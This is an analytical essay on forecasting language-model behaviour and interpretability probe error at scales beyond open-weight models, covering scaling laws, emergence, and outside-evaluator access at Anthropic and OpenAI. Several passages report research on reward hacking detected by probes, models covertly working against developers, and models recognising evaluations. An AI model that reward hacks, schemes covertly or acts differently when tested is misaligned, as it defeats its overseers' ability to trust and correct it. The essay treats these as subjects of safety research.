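OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty, before training ended. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted the scaling law only to problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore couldn't have revealed a skill that the small models lacked altogether.

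Meta wanted to predict the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy is awkward to extrapolate, because a small model that guesses gets about a quarter of the questions right, and more compute may not change that for a while. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a way around this in two steps:

1. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. For the best model size at each compute budget, it measured how improbable the model found the correct answers (their negative log-likelihood). It fitted a straight line to these values and extended the line to the 405B model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
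2. It fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this improbability into accuracy, using the same small models and the older, larger Llama 2 models. Reading the curve at the value from step 1 gave the forecast.

Step 1 covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute. Step 2 may have covered only a 45-fold increase, since the largest Llama 2 model was trained with about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was slightly too low, but Meta doesn't state by how much. GPT-4 had scored 96% on ARC a year earlier, so a model like Llama 3.1 405B was probably going to come close to the maximum score, and even a rough forecast can't miss by much in that range.

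One of the few recent forecasts with a published error comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a loss formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted the loss of five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. These models learn from records of particle collisions, so the result may not carry over to text. Expressing the error as a percentage of total loss also makes it look smaller. If a model's loss is 2.0 and 1.7 of that would remain at any scale, a miss of 0.01 is 0.5% of the total loss but about 3% of the part that training can reduce.

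Forecasts for sparse models have been tested less extensively. Abnar et al. and Zhao et al. tested their scaling laws only on models far smaller than Kimi K2, and no published forecast with a stated error seems to cover a sparse model as large as Kimi K2.

### When a trend reverses

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question in one entry, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether placing the bet was the right decision. A model that judges the decision by its outcome gets these questions wrong.

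Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI notes that Wei and colleagues had recently found a similar reversal. Such results form a U when plotted against scale. One plausible explanation is that medium-sized models learn a shortcut, judging a decision by its outcome, that the smallest models haven't learned and the largest have learned not to use. GPT-4 was also trained differently from OpenAI's earlier models, so size may not be the only cause.

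A researcher who had only the falling half of the U-shaped curve would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling, however well the line fitted. The small models' scores can't be used to predict where the turning point is. For a value representation, the turning point could be at a larger scale than any open-weight model.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if small models lacked them and larger ones had them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives modular arithmetic as an example. Small models couldn't do it, and accuracy began to climb abruptly once training compute passed about 10²² FLOP. If abilities develop this way, researchers can't foresee the jump by testing a series of progressively larger models that ends below it.

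Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric can create the jump. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. The chance of a fully correct answer is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Counting only fully correct answers can therefore make steady progress on each digit look like a sudden new ability.

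This reply explains some cases but probably not all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some jumps persisted. Testing too few models can also make a steep but smooth curve look like a jump.

The same thing can happen with moral verdicts. Suppose "justified" and "wrong" are the only likely continuations, and the probability of "justified" rises from 0.40 to 0.47 to 0.54 over three model sizes. The verdict flips from "wrong" to "justified" at the largest size, so a table of verdicts would suggest an abrupt change, even though the probability rose steadily and a researcher could have extrapolated it. A probe's error behaves more like the probabilities than the verdicts, because AUROC uses the ranking of all the scores and has no cutoff.

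### How often do benchmark forecasts fail?

Lourie and his co-authors reexamined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed version of the pre-training loss. On the other 28, the score fell with scale, rose and fell, scattered too widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

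That 39% isn't a general success rate. Gadre and colleagues tested their forecasts on a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for models that small. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models with up to 1 billion parameters but showed one in another set with a wider range of losses.

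Their other main finding is that the result of ordering models by loss depends on which text the loss is measured on. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. A researcher who uses loss as the axis of a scale ladder should therefore measure it on at least two kinds of text and check that the models stay in the same order.

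Averages over many tasks have been easier to predict than results on single tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Owen in which compute predicted overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. Averaging probably helps because differences between tasks partly cancel out. Similarly, a researcher might be able to forecast a model's average agreement with human ratings over several hundred acts, but not its judgment of any one act.

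### Can many families replace one long one?

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to get around the small number of sizes in each family by pooling 77 base models from 21 families. Compute isn't comparable across families, so they replaced it with capability scores. Their method has three parts:

1. They reduced each model's results on eight standard benchmarks to three numbers, *S*, which together captured about 97% of the variation between models. The most important number, a general capability score, captured nearly 80% alone.
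2. Within a family, these numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: *S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*. Each family has its own *θ* and *ν*, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute.
3. They predicted performance on a new task from *S* with an S-shaped curve shared by all families: score ≈ *σ*(*β* · *S* + *α*), where *σ* squeezes any number to between 0 and 1.

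"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" predicted how well larger models would do from a curve based on benchmark scores. It usually fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. The curve predicted performance on four supposedly emergent tasks, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, much better than compute did. The paper's formulas were published in May 2024 and tested that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. The forecasts mostly held up, although those for mathematics problems without written-out reasoning were somewhat off. In another test, on agent tasks, the forecasts were too low.

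The formula requires the larger model's own benchmark scores, which makes the 450-fold distance less impressive. It predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on several others, so it can't forecast a model that doesn't exist yet. Relying on benchmark scores is partly an advantage for closed systems, since outsiders can obtain them even when they don't know a model's size. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict GPT-4's results on agent tasks from those of weaker models.

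They also tried forecasting from compute within a single family and concluded that this usually takes at least five models. Even then, Qwen1.5 and OPT (an older Meta family) each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another. Most current families have fewer than five dense sizes.

Later tests of the method have had mixed results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applied it to 19 reasoning tasks, using a sample of 4,395 models. On held-out data, the method's average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for a forecast from model size alone (the scores are on a transformed scale, so errors can exceed 1). The error ranged from 0.09 on questions about a small table to 10.1 on questions about the order of events. The study also proposes an alternative that separates size from capability, which had an average error of 1.16, but the improvement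 could be due to chance. It also suggests that the general capability score is largely a proxy for size.

The method also has trouble when many scores are missing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested it on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 77% of the scores missing, and a method designed for incomplete data did better. More elaborate formulas don't always help. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts scores from estimated skills, but was slightly less accurate than a simple baseline that used model family and compute.

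### Forecasts of behavior and values

Wu and Wei mention earlier studies in which sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user over the truth, grew with model size. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as capability rose. Both trends come from models that researchers had already tested. Forecasts that give a number for a larger model before anyone tests it seem to be very rare for sycophancy, refusal or stated preferences.

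Ruan and colleagues published data that allow a rough test of something similar. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and a higher score means the model favors the true answers. The scores below are for base models.

| Family | Training tokens | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.3T | 0.475 (70M) | 0.330 (12B) |
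| OPT | 0.18T | 0.429 (125M) | 0.354 (66B) |
| Llama 2 | 2T | 0.390 (7B) | 0.449 (70B) |
| Qwen1.5 | 2.4T to 4T | 0.383 (0.5B) | 0.596 (72B) |

Within Qwen1.5, the scores of the small models predict those of the larger ones to within 0.01. A straight line fitted to the five smallest models, up to 14B, with size on a logarithmic axis, gives 0.565 for the 32B model and 0.603 for the 72B. The measured scores were 0.574 and 0.596. This fit was calculated after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than a registered forecast, but such a small error over a fivefold increase in size is encouraging.

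Pythia's scores also lie close to a line, but it slopes downward. Extending it to 72 billion parameters gives about 0.28, less than half of Qwen1.5's score at that size. Size alone can't explain the difference, because OPT still scored 0.354 with 66 billion parameters. Pythia and OPT, the two families whose scores fell, had far less training text, which may be why. A researcher in 2023 with only those two families could reasonably have concluded that larger models become less truthful.

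Post-training makes such forecasts harder still. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.066 higher than the base model, slightly more than the gain from making the base model ten times larger. Among closed systems, Claude Instant 1.1 scored 0.66 and GPT-4 scored 0.59, although GPT-4 scored higher on MMLU (86% to 73%). The companies reported these closed-model scores themselves, so they may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that post-training choices can affect this kind of behavior more than the model's capability does.

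Refusal is probably hard to predict from smaller models too. K2-Horizon's developers post-trained some sizes differently, so extrapolating the family's refusal scores to a larger model would partly mean guessing how they will train it.

### Which quantities have been predictable?

| Quantity | Distance from the fitted models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | at least 10,000 times the compute | accurate, no figure given |
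| GPT-4's HumanEval pass rate (OpenAI) | at least 1,000 times the compute | close, except on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3.1 405B's ARC accuracy (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3,800 times the compute | slightly too low |
| Loss of particle-physics models (*Predict before you train*) | up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% off on average |
| Supposedly emergent tasks (Ruan and colleagues) | up to about 450 times the compute, using the larger model's benchmark scores | mostly close |
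| Qwen1.5's TruthfulQA score (calculated above) | up to 5 times the size | less than 0.01 off |
| Probe error (Wu and Wei) | usually 2 to 3 times the size | within 0.02 in 72% of cases |

The successful forecasts are mostly of quantities that change gradually and average over many examples, in models trained in much the same way. Loss is the best example. Probe error also changes gradually, and Wu and Wei averaged it over a large test set, which may be why it behaves more like loss than like a score on a single task. But their forecasts span a much smaller increase in scale. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on similar amounts of text, so a model two or three times the size used only about two or three times the compute.

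The further a curve is extrapolated, the more its formula matters. OpenAI's curve includes a constant for loss that scaling can't remove, but Wu and Wei's size law predicts that probe error keeps falling toward zero. Mislabeled examples alone could keep it above zero. A curve with a minimum error of, say, 0.02 and a curve with no minimum can both pass through the errors measured on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 72B. Between those sizes they differ by at most 0.005, well within the scatter of the seven models, so we can't tell from the available models which is right. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the first curve predicts an error of 0.032 and the second predicts 0.024.

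A probe's predictability probably also depends on what it detects. Post-training targets a model's moral verdicts more than its factual knowledge, so the trend of a permissibility probe could resemble the TruthfulQA scores more than loss. Those scores follow a regular trend within a family, but they rise in some families and fall in others.

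## What would justify a claim about models larger than any that can be opened?

To justify a claim about models larger than any open-weight one, researchers would need a forecast they had already tested on open-weight models, with a range of uncertainty wide enough to cover developers whose models they have never seen. No published study seems to provide such a forecast. The evidence supports the modest claim that a probe could probably still read a property such as truth in a closed frontier system, but it doesn't support a precise figure for the probe's error there. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model acts on what the probe reads, let alone that its values are good.

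### Seven conditions

1. Researchers measure the same quantity at every size. Otherwise a change in the measurement can look like a change in the models. Wu and Wei meet this condition, because every probe for a given task faces the same test examples. Manek's direct questions about testing show how a study can miss it. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of them, while the Qwen and Gemma models answered every one, so the accuracy figures cover different sets of questions.
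2. The series has enough sizes, over a wide enough range, to tell rival curves apart. Qwen2.5 has seven, more than any other current dense family, and even those leave room for very different predictions.
3. Researchers register a forecast and then test it on the largest open-weight model. Anyone who picks the curve after seeing the results can fit almost anything. Wu and Wei recorded each prediction before measuring the next model, but their largest had 72 billion parameters. No published forecast of probe error seems to cover Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K3. A forecast for K3 would also have to name its size axis in advance, since that choice alone can double the predicted error.
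4. The range of uncertainty includes differences between families. A closed system belongs to a family that outsiders have never measured, and all of Wu and Wei's forecasts stay within one family.
5. The closed system has a known position on the axis. Companies keep parameter counts secret, sometimes even from evaluators they let in. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, a nonprofit that otherwise has about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams.
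6. Researchers have a reason to rule out a change of regime, a point beyond which different processes produce the result. Manek's probes for evaluation awareness show the danger. A power law fitted to his three smallest Qwen2.5 models predicts an error of 0.17 at 7 billion parameters, and the measured error was 0.31. His method may have caused the jump, but nobody could have seen it coming from the small models.
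7. The closed system had similar post-training, or researchers have measured what post-training does. Wu and Wei measured this for truth, and the pattern survived. For a model's own moral verdicts, nobody seems to have measured it over a wide range of sizes.

### Two curves through the same seven models

Wu and Wei's law for the truth probe on Qwen2.5 is *E* = 0.147 × *N*^(−0.216), with *N* in billions of parameters. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The following curve bends slightly:

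*E* = 0.149 × *N*^(−0.274 + 0.035 log₁₀ *N*)

The extra term makes the slope shallower as *N* grows. At the seven Qwen2.5 sizes, the two predictions differ by at most about 0.011, and the measured errors are up to 0.012 away from the straight line. At 0.5 billion parameters, the bent curve is closer than the straight line to the measured 0.18.

| Parameters | Error on the straight line | Error on the bent curve |
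|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.171 | 0.181 |
| 7B | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| 72B | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| 405B | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 720B | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| 7,200B | 0.022 | 0.043 |

At 7.2 trillion parameters, the bent curve predicts twice the error. It turns upward near 8 trillion, which would mean that models beyond that size are harder to probe as they grow.

The bent curve is invented for this comparison, and there is no particular reason to think real models follow it, but the seven measurements can't exclude it. More sizes between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters wouldn't help much, because the two curves are so close there. A dense Qwen2.5 model with 405 billion parameters would be much more useful, because the predictions differ by 0.010 at that size, and the published fit implies that single models usually land within about 10% of the line, or 0.004. Alibaba never released such a model. Llama 3.1 reaches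 405 billion, but has too few smaller sizes to pin down either curve.

### How wide should the range be?

The measured error on Qwen2.5 72B was 0.056. With Qwen2.5's exponent of about 0.22, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by 10^(−0.22), or about 0.60. The exponent has a standard error of 0.02. Two standard errors either way give exponents from 0.18 to 0.26, and the factor then ranges from 0.66 down to 0.55. (With only seven models, this is roughly a 90% range, not the usual 95%.)

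That range applies to a larger Qwen2.5 model. For a closed model of unknown family, the relevant spread is between families. The same tenfold step multiplies the error by about 0.4 in Qwen3.5 and 0.79 in Ministral 3.

| Size compared with Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5's slope | Two standard errors either way | Slopes of the five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.034 | 0.031 to 0.037 | 0.022 to 0.044 |
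| 100 times | 0.020 | 0.017 to 0.024 | 0.009 to 0.035 |

At ten times the size, the range across families is more than three times as wide as the range for Qwen2.5 alone. A researcher who reports only the standard error of one family's slope will therefore sound far too certain about a closed system.

Even the wider range is probably too narrow, because five families are a small sample. If a sixth family were a random draw from the same population, its slope would fall between the smallest and largest of the five only two-thirds of the time. If slopes follow a bell curve, a rougher calculation gives a tenfold factor for a new family of between about 0.3 and 1.1, with 90% confidence. A factor above 1 means the probe gets worse as models grow. That is hard to believe for a truth probe, since error fell with size in every family Wu and Wei tested, but five slopes alone can't rule it out.

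The closed system's size is also uncertain. If its dense-equivalent size is between 3 and 30 times that of Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen2.5's slope gives a predicted error between 0.027 and 0.044. Using the slopes of all five families widens the range to between 0.014 and 0.050, with the high figure more than three times the low one. The calculation doesn't account for the families' different starting levels, the possibility that the closed system is sparse, or its developer's post-training.

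### Four claims of different strength

Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so a probe with any of these predicted errors would be good. The uncertainty makes a numerical forecast nearly useless, but it hardly affects the claim that a probe would still work.

| Claim about the closed system | What it depends on most |
|---|---|
| The property is still readable | No change of regime, and post-training that leaves the signal in place |
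| It has the same direction or structure | A measure of structure at every size, and a map between models tested on new sentences |
| It still governs behavior | Interventions at every size, and similar post-training |
| The model is aligned | Evidence about its conduct in many situations, which no single trend can supply |

Readability is the easiest claim to support, partly because it claims so little. Even this claim needs the control with an untrained network.

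A claim about structure needs a measurement other than a probe's score. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, a probe scored equally well on the two trained networks even though their structures differed. Their training differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. An ordinary training setting can therefore change a network's structure without changing the probe's score.

Besides predicting activations from the property, Kutluozen and colleagues propose two other tests. One checks whether the property lines up with the directions in which activations vary most. The other checks whether a probe fitted in one setting still works in another. To apply the second test to permissibility, a researcher could fit the probe to one-line descriptions of acts and test it on long conversations. A failure would count against the strict kind of structure they define, but a pass wouldn't prove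 it. A property that a model encodes faithfully along a curve would also fail. Six pretrained vision models did better than random networks on these tests but still fell well short of the strict standard. It is an open question whether larger language models come closer to it than small ones.

To claim that a representation still governs behavior, researchers have to change that representation and watch what the model does, at every model size they study. A probe's score is a poor substitute. In Manek's study, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B had the best probe scores in their family, yet both did no better than guessing when he asked them directly whether a prompt came from a test. Post-training matters more for this claim than for the claim that a probe can read the representation, because developers use post-training to change what models do.

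None of this justifies a claim about alignment. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that probes can detect a clear internal signal when a model is reward hacking, which means earning its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grading. This is useful for catching misconduct, but it also shows that a model can misbehave while the signal of its misconduct is easy to read.

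The same could happen with permissibility. A probe on a very capable model might predict what people consider wrong with almost no error, even if the model gives this no weight when it chooses what to do. Alignment also involves many values at once, and it covers how a model behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

### The case for extrapolating

Wu and Wei's size law held, with different constants, for models from four developers. As far as outsiders can tell, companies make closed systems in much the same way as open ones. It would be odd if such a regular pattern ended exactly at the size of the largest model available for download.

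Closed systems also provide some indirect evidence. Wu and Wei, one of whom works at Anthropic, call probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. They took the CC++ design from a paper on "production-grade defenses" against jailbreaks. Companies would have little reason to build such defenses if probes failed on their own models. Probes can therefore probably detect harmful requests in at least some closed systems, although this evidence doesn't give outsiders a slope or an error to compare with a forecast.

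The short capability lag also helps. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index about eight months after GPT-5 came out, so researchers could test a claim about "models as capable as GPT-5" on an open-weight model within a year. If probes broke down at that level of capability, researchers who tested them on such a model could already have noticed.

These arguments are good enough for claims about readability but much weaker for anything more exact. The five families were trained similarly, yet the steepest exponent is about four times the shallowest, so similar training is better evidence for the direction of a trend than for its size. The lag between open-weight and frontier models is even weaker evidence about internals, because two models can reach the same score in different ways.

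### The case against

A power law describes a pattern without explaining it, and the seven Qwen2.5 errors don't show how far the pattern extends. On benchmarks such as Hindsight Neglect, trends reversed at scales that nobody had yet tested. But this objection alone isn't enough to reject extrapolation, because it applies equally to forecasts of training loss, which have succeeded over very large increases in scale.

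A claim about larger models is easier to justify if the measured quantity has a reason to keep changing in the same direction as models grow. Truth plausibly has one, because knowing facts helps a model predict text. A developer who lowers the loss should therefore get a model that stores more facts and separates true statements from false ones more reliably. The same reasoning applies to information about what people consider wrong, because so much text depends on it. It doesn't apply to a model's own verdicts about what is wrong, because a developer can change those in post-training without changing the loss.

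The objection about heavy reinforcement learning is harder to answer. OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine misbehavior in what OpenAI calls its largest reinforcement learning run to date, but outsiders cannot judge how that run compares with the training behind any open-weight model. Training that rewards results could change which representations influence a model's actions while leaving its representations of truth and harm readable, and a forecast from base models would miss that change.

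Researchers can at least measure the effect of post-training where they have the whole recipe. According to Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), Goodfire used Ai2's fully open post-training pipeline to predict changes in a model's behavior, trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and test fixes. Researchers could study value representations in the same pipeline by probing OLMo models before and after each stage, at every available size. The results would cover only one developer's recipe, but they would show how much post-training can change a probe's error or a direction's influence, and researchers could widen the range for a closed system by that amount.

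If a model recognizes short moral dilemmas as exam questions, a probe fitted to them may measure how the model represents exam questions rather than moral dilemmas. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about a model outside the settings in which researchers tested it. He was talking about evaluations in general, but the same concern applies to probes because their training sentences are also a specific setting.

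The evidence that this awareness grows with model size is mixed, and Manek found that it decreased with size in Gemma 2. But the largest model he tested had only 32 billion parameters, so his results give little reassurance about frontier systems. A practical precaution is to fit the permissibility probe to test-like sentences, then measure its error on both those sentences and records of ordinary use. If the gap between the two errors widens as models grow, the researcher should not extrapolate from the test sentences.

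### Can a company run the test for outsiders?

A company can check a forecast without letting anyone see its weights. Outside researchers would publish a prediction with a range, then send the company the labeled examples and the code for the probe. The company would run the code on its own model and report the probe's error. Two controls would make mistakes and selective reporting easier to spot. The company could run the same code on an open-weight model for which outsiders already know the probe's error. The researchers could also include an unmarked copy of the dataset with shuffled labels, on which any correct run gives an error of about 0.5.

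The researchers would have to fix the number of labels in advance, because with few labels the result also depends on *B*, the constant in Wu and Wei's label law that sets how quickly a probe approaches its lowest error. *B* ranges from 400 in Qwen3.5 to 3,400 in Qwen2.5. If a model equivalent to a dense one with 720 billion parameters had a lowest possible error of 0.035, the law would predict an error with 1,000 labels of 0.042 for the smaller *B* and 0.088 for the larger. With a million labels the difference disappears, and the result depends only on the quantity the researchers want to test.

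The company could also keep its parameter count private and report the model's loss on an agreed passage, which would allow a comparison with open-weight models by loss. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi mentions a small step in this direction: OpenAI recently released data on its models' perplexity, another way of expressing loss, over time. If outsiders can measure open-weight models on the same text, such data could help fill one of the largest gaps in any forecast.

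System cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model, would be a natural place for the results. If a company reported the same probe on several of its models, from the smallest to the largest, outsiders would learn the slope for that closed family. The range for a closed system is so wide because this slope is unknown, so a single probe error would be of limited use to them.

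### What can embedded evaluators see?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, Reuters reports, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

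METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August report. A forecast about representations would also need a reviewer who can reject a company's interpretation of its own measurements. But model architecture is off limits, so METR might be able to measure a probe's error without learning the parameter count to plot it against. Plotting the error against loss instead would avoid that problem.

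OpenAI's arrangements came in November and are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups:

- Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will examine the large reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
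- Goodfire will analyze the internals of models during training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Several critics consider this much less than OpenAI promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and chooses which staff Apollo may interview.

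Goodfire's work comes closest to a study of representations. Its access includes internal signals from training runs, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese technology news report. Goodfire's findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Goodfire also has a financial interest, because it sells its tools to AI developers. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

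None of the announced plans mentions testing a registered forecast of how a representation changes with scale. This isn't surprising, since the evaluators are there to look for misbehavior, but such a test would take little extra work. Apollo will have training checkpoints and computing power for its own experiments, and a team with that access could run one fixed probe on each checkpoint of a frontier model.

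Outside evaluators might find it harder to publish a result than to get it. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a model's parameter count, the outsiders who made the forecast might never learn it. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable ones.

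### Would retired weights help?

A company could also publish a closed model's weights once it stops selling access to the model. Anyone could then test any forecast on the model, repeat the test, and try interventions that the company might not run for them.

The weights of older closed models wouldn't let researchers test their laws at greater training compute, though. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which, like GPT-4's figure, is less than Llama 3.1 405B's. But researchers could use those weights to test how well their laws hold under a closed developer's design and post-training. They could fit the laws to open-weight families, predict a probe's error on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measure how far off the prediction was. To test a forecast at much greater compute than Llama's, they would need a model more like Grok 4.
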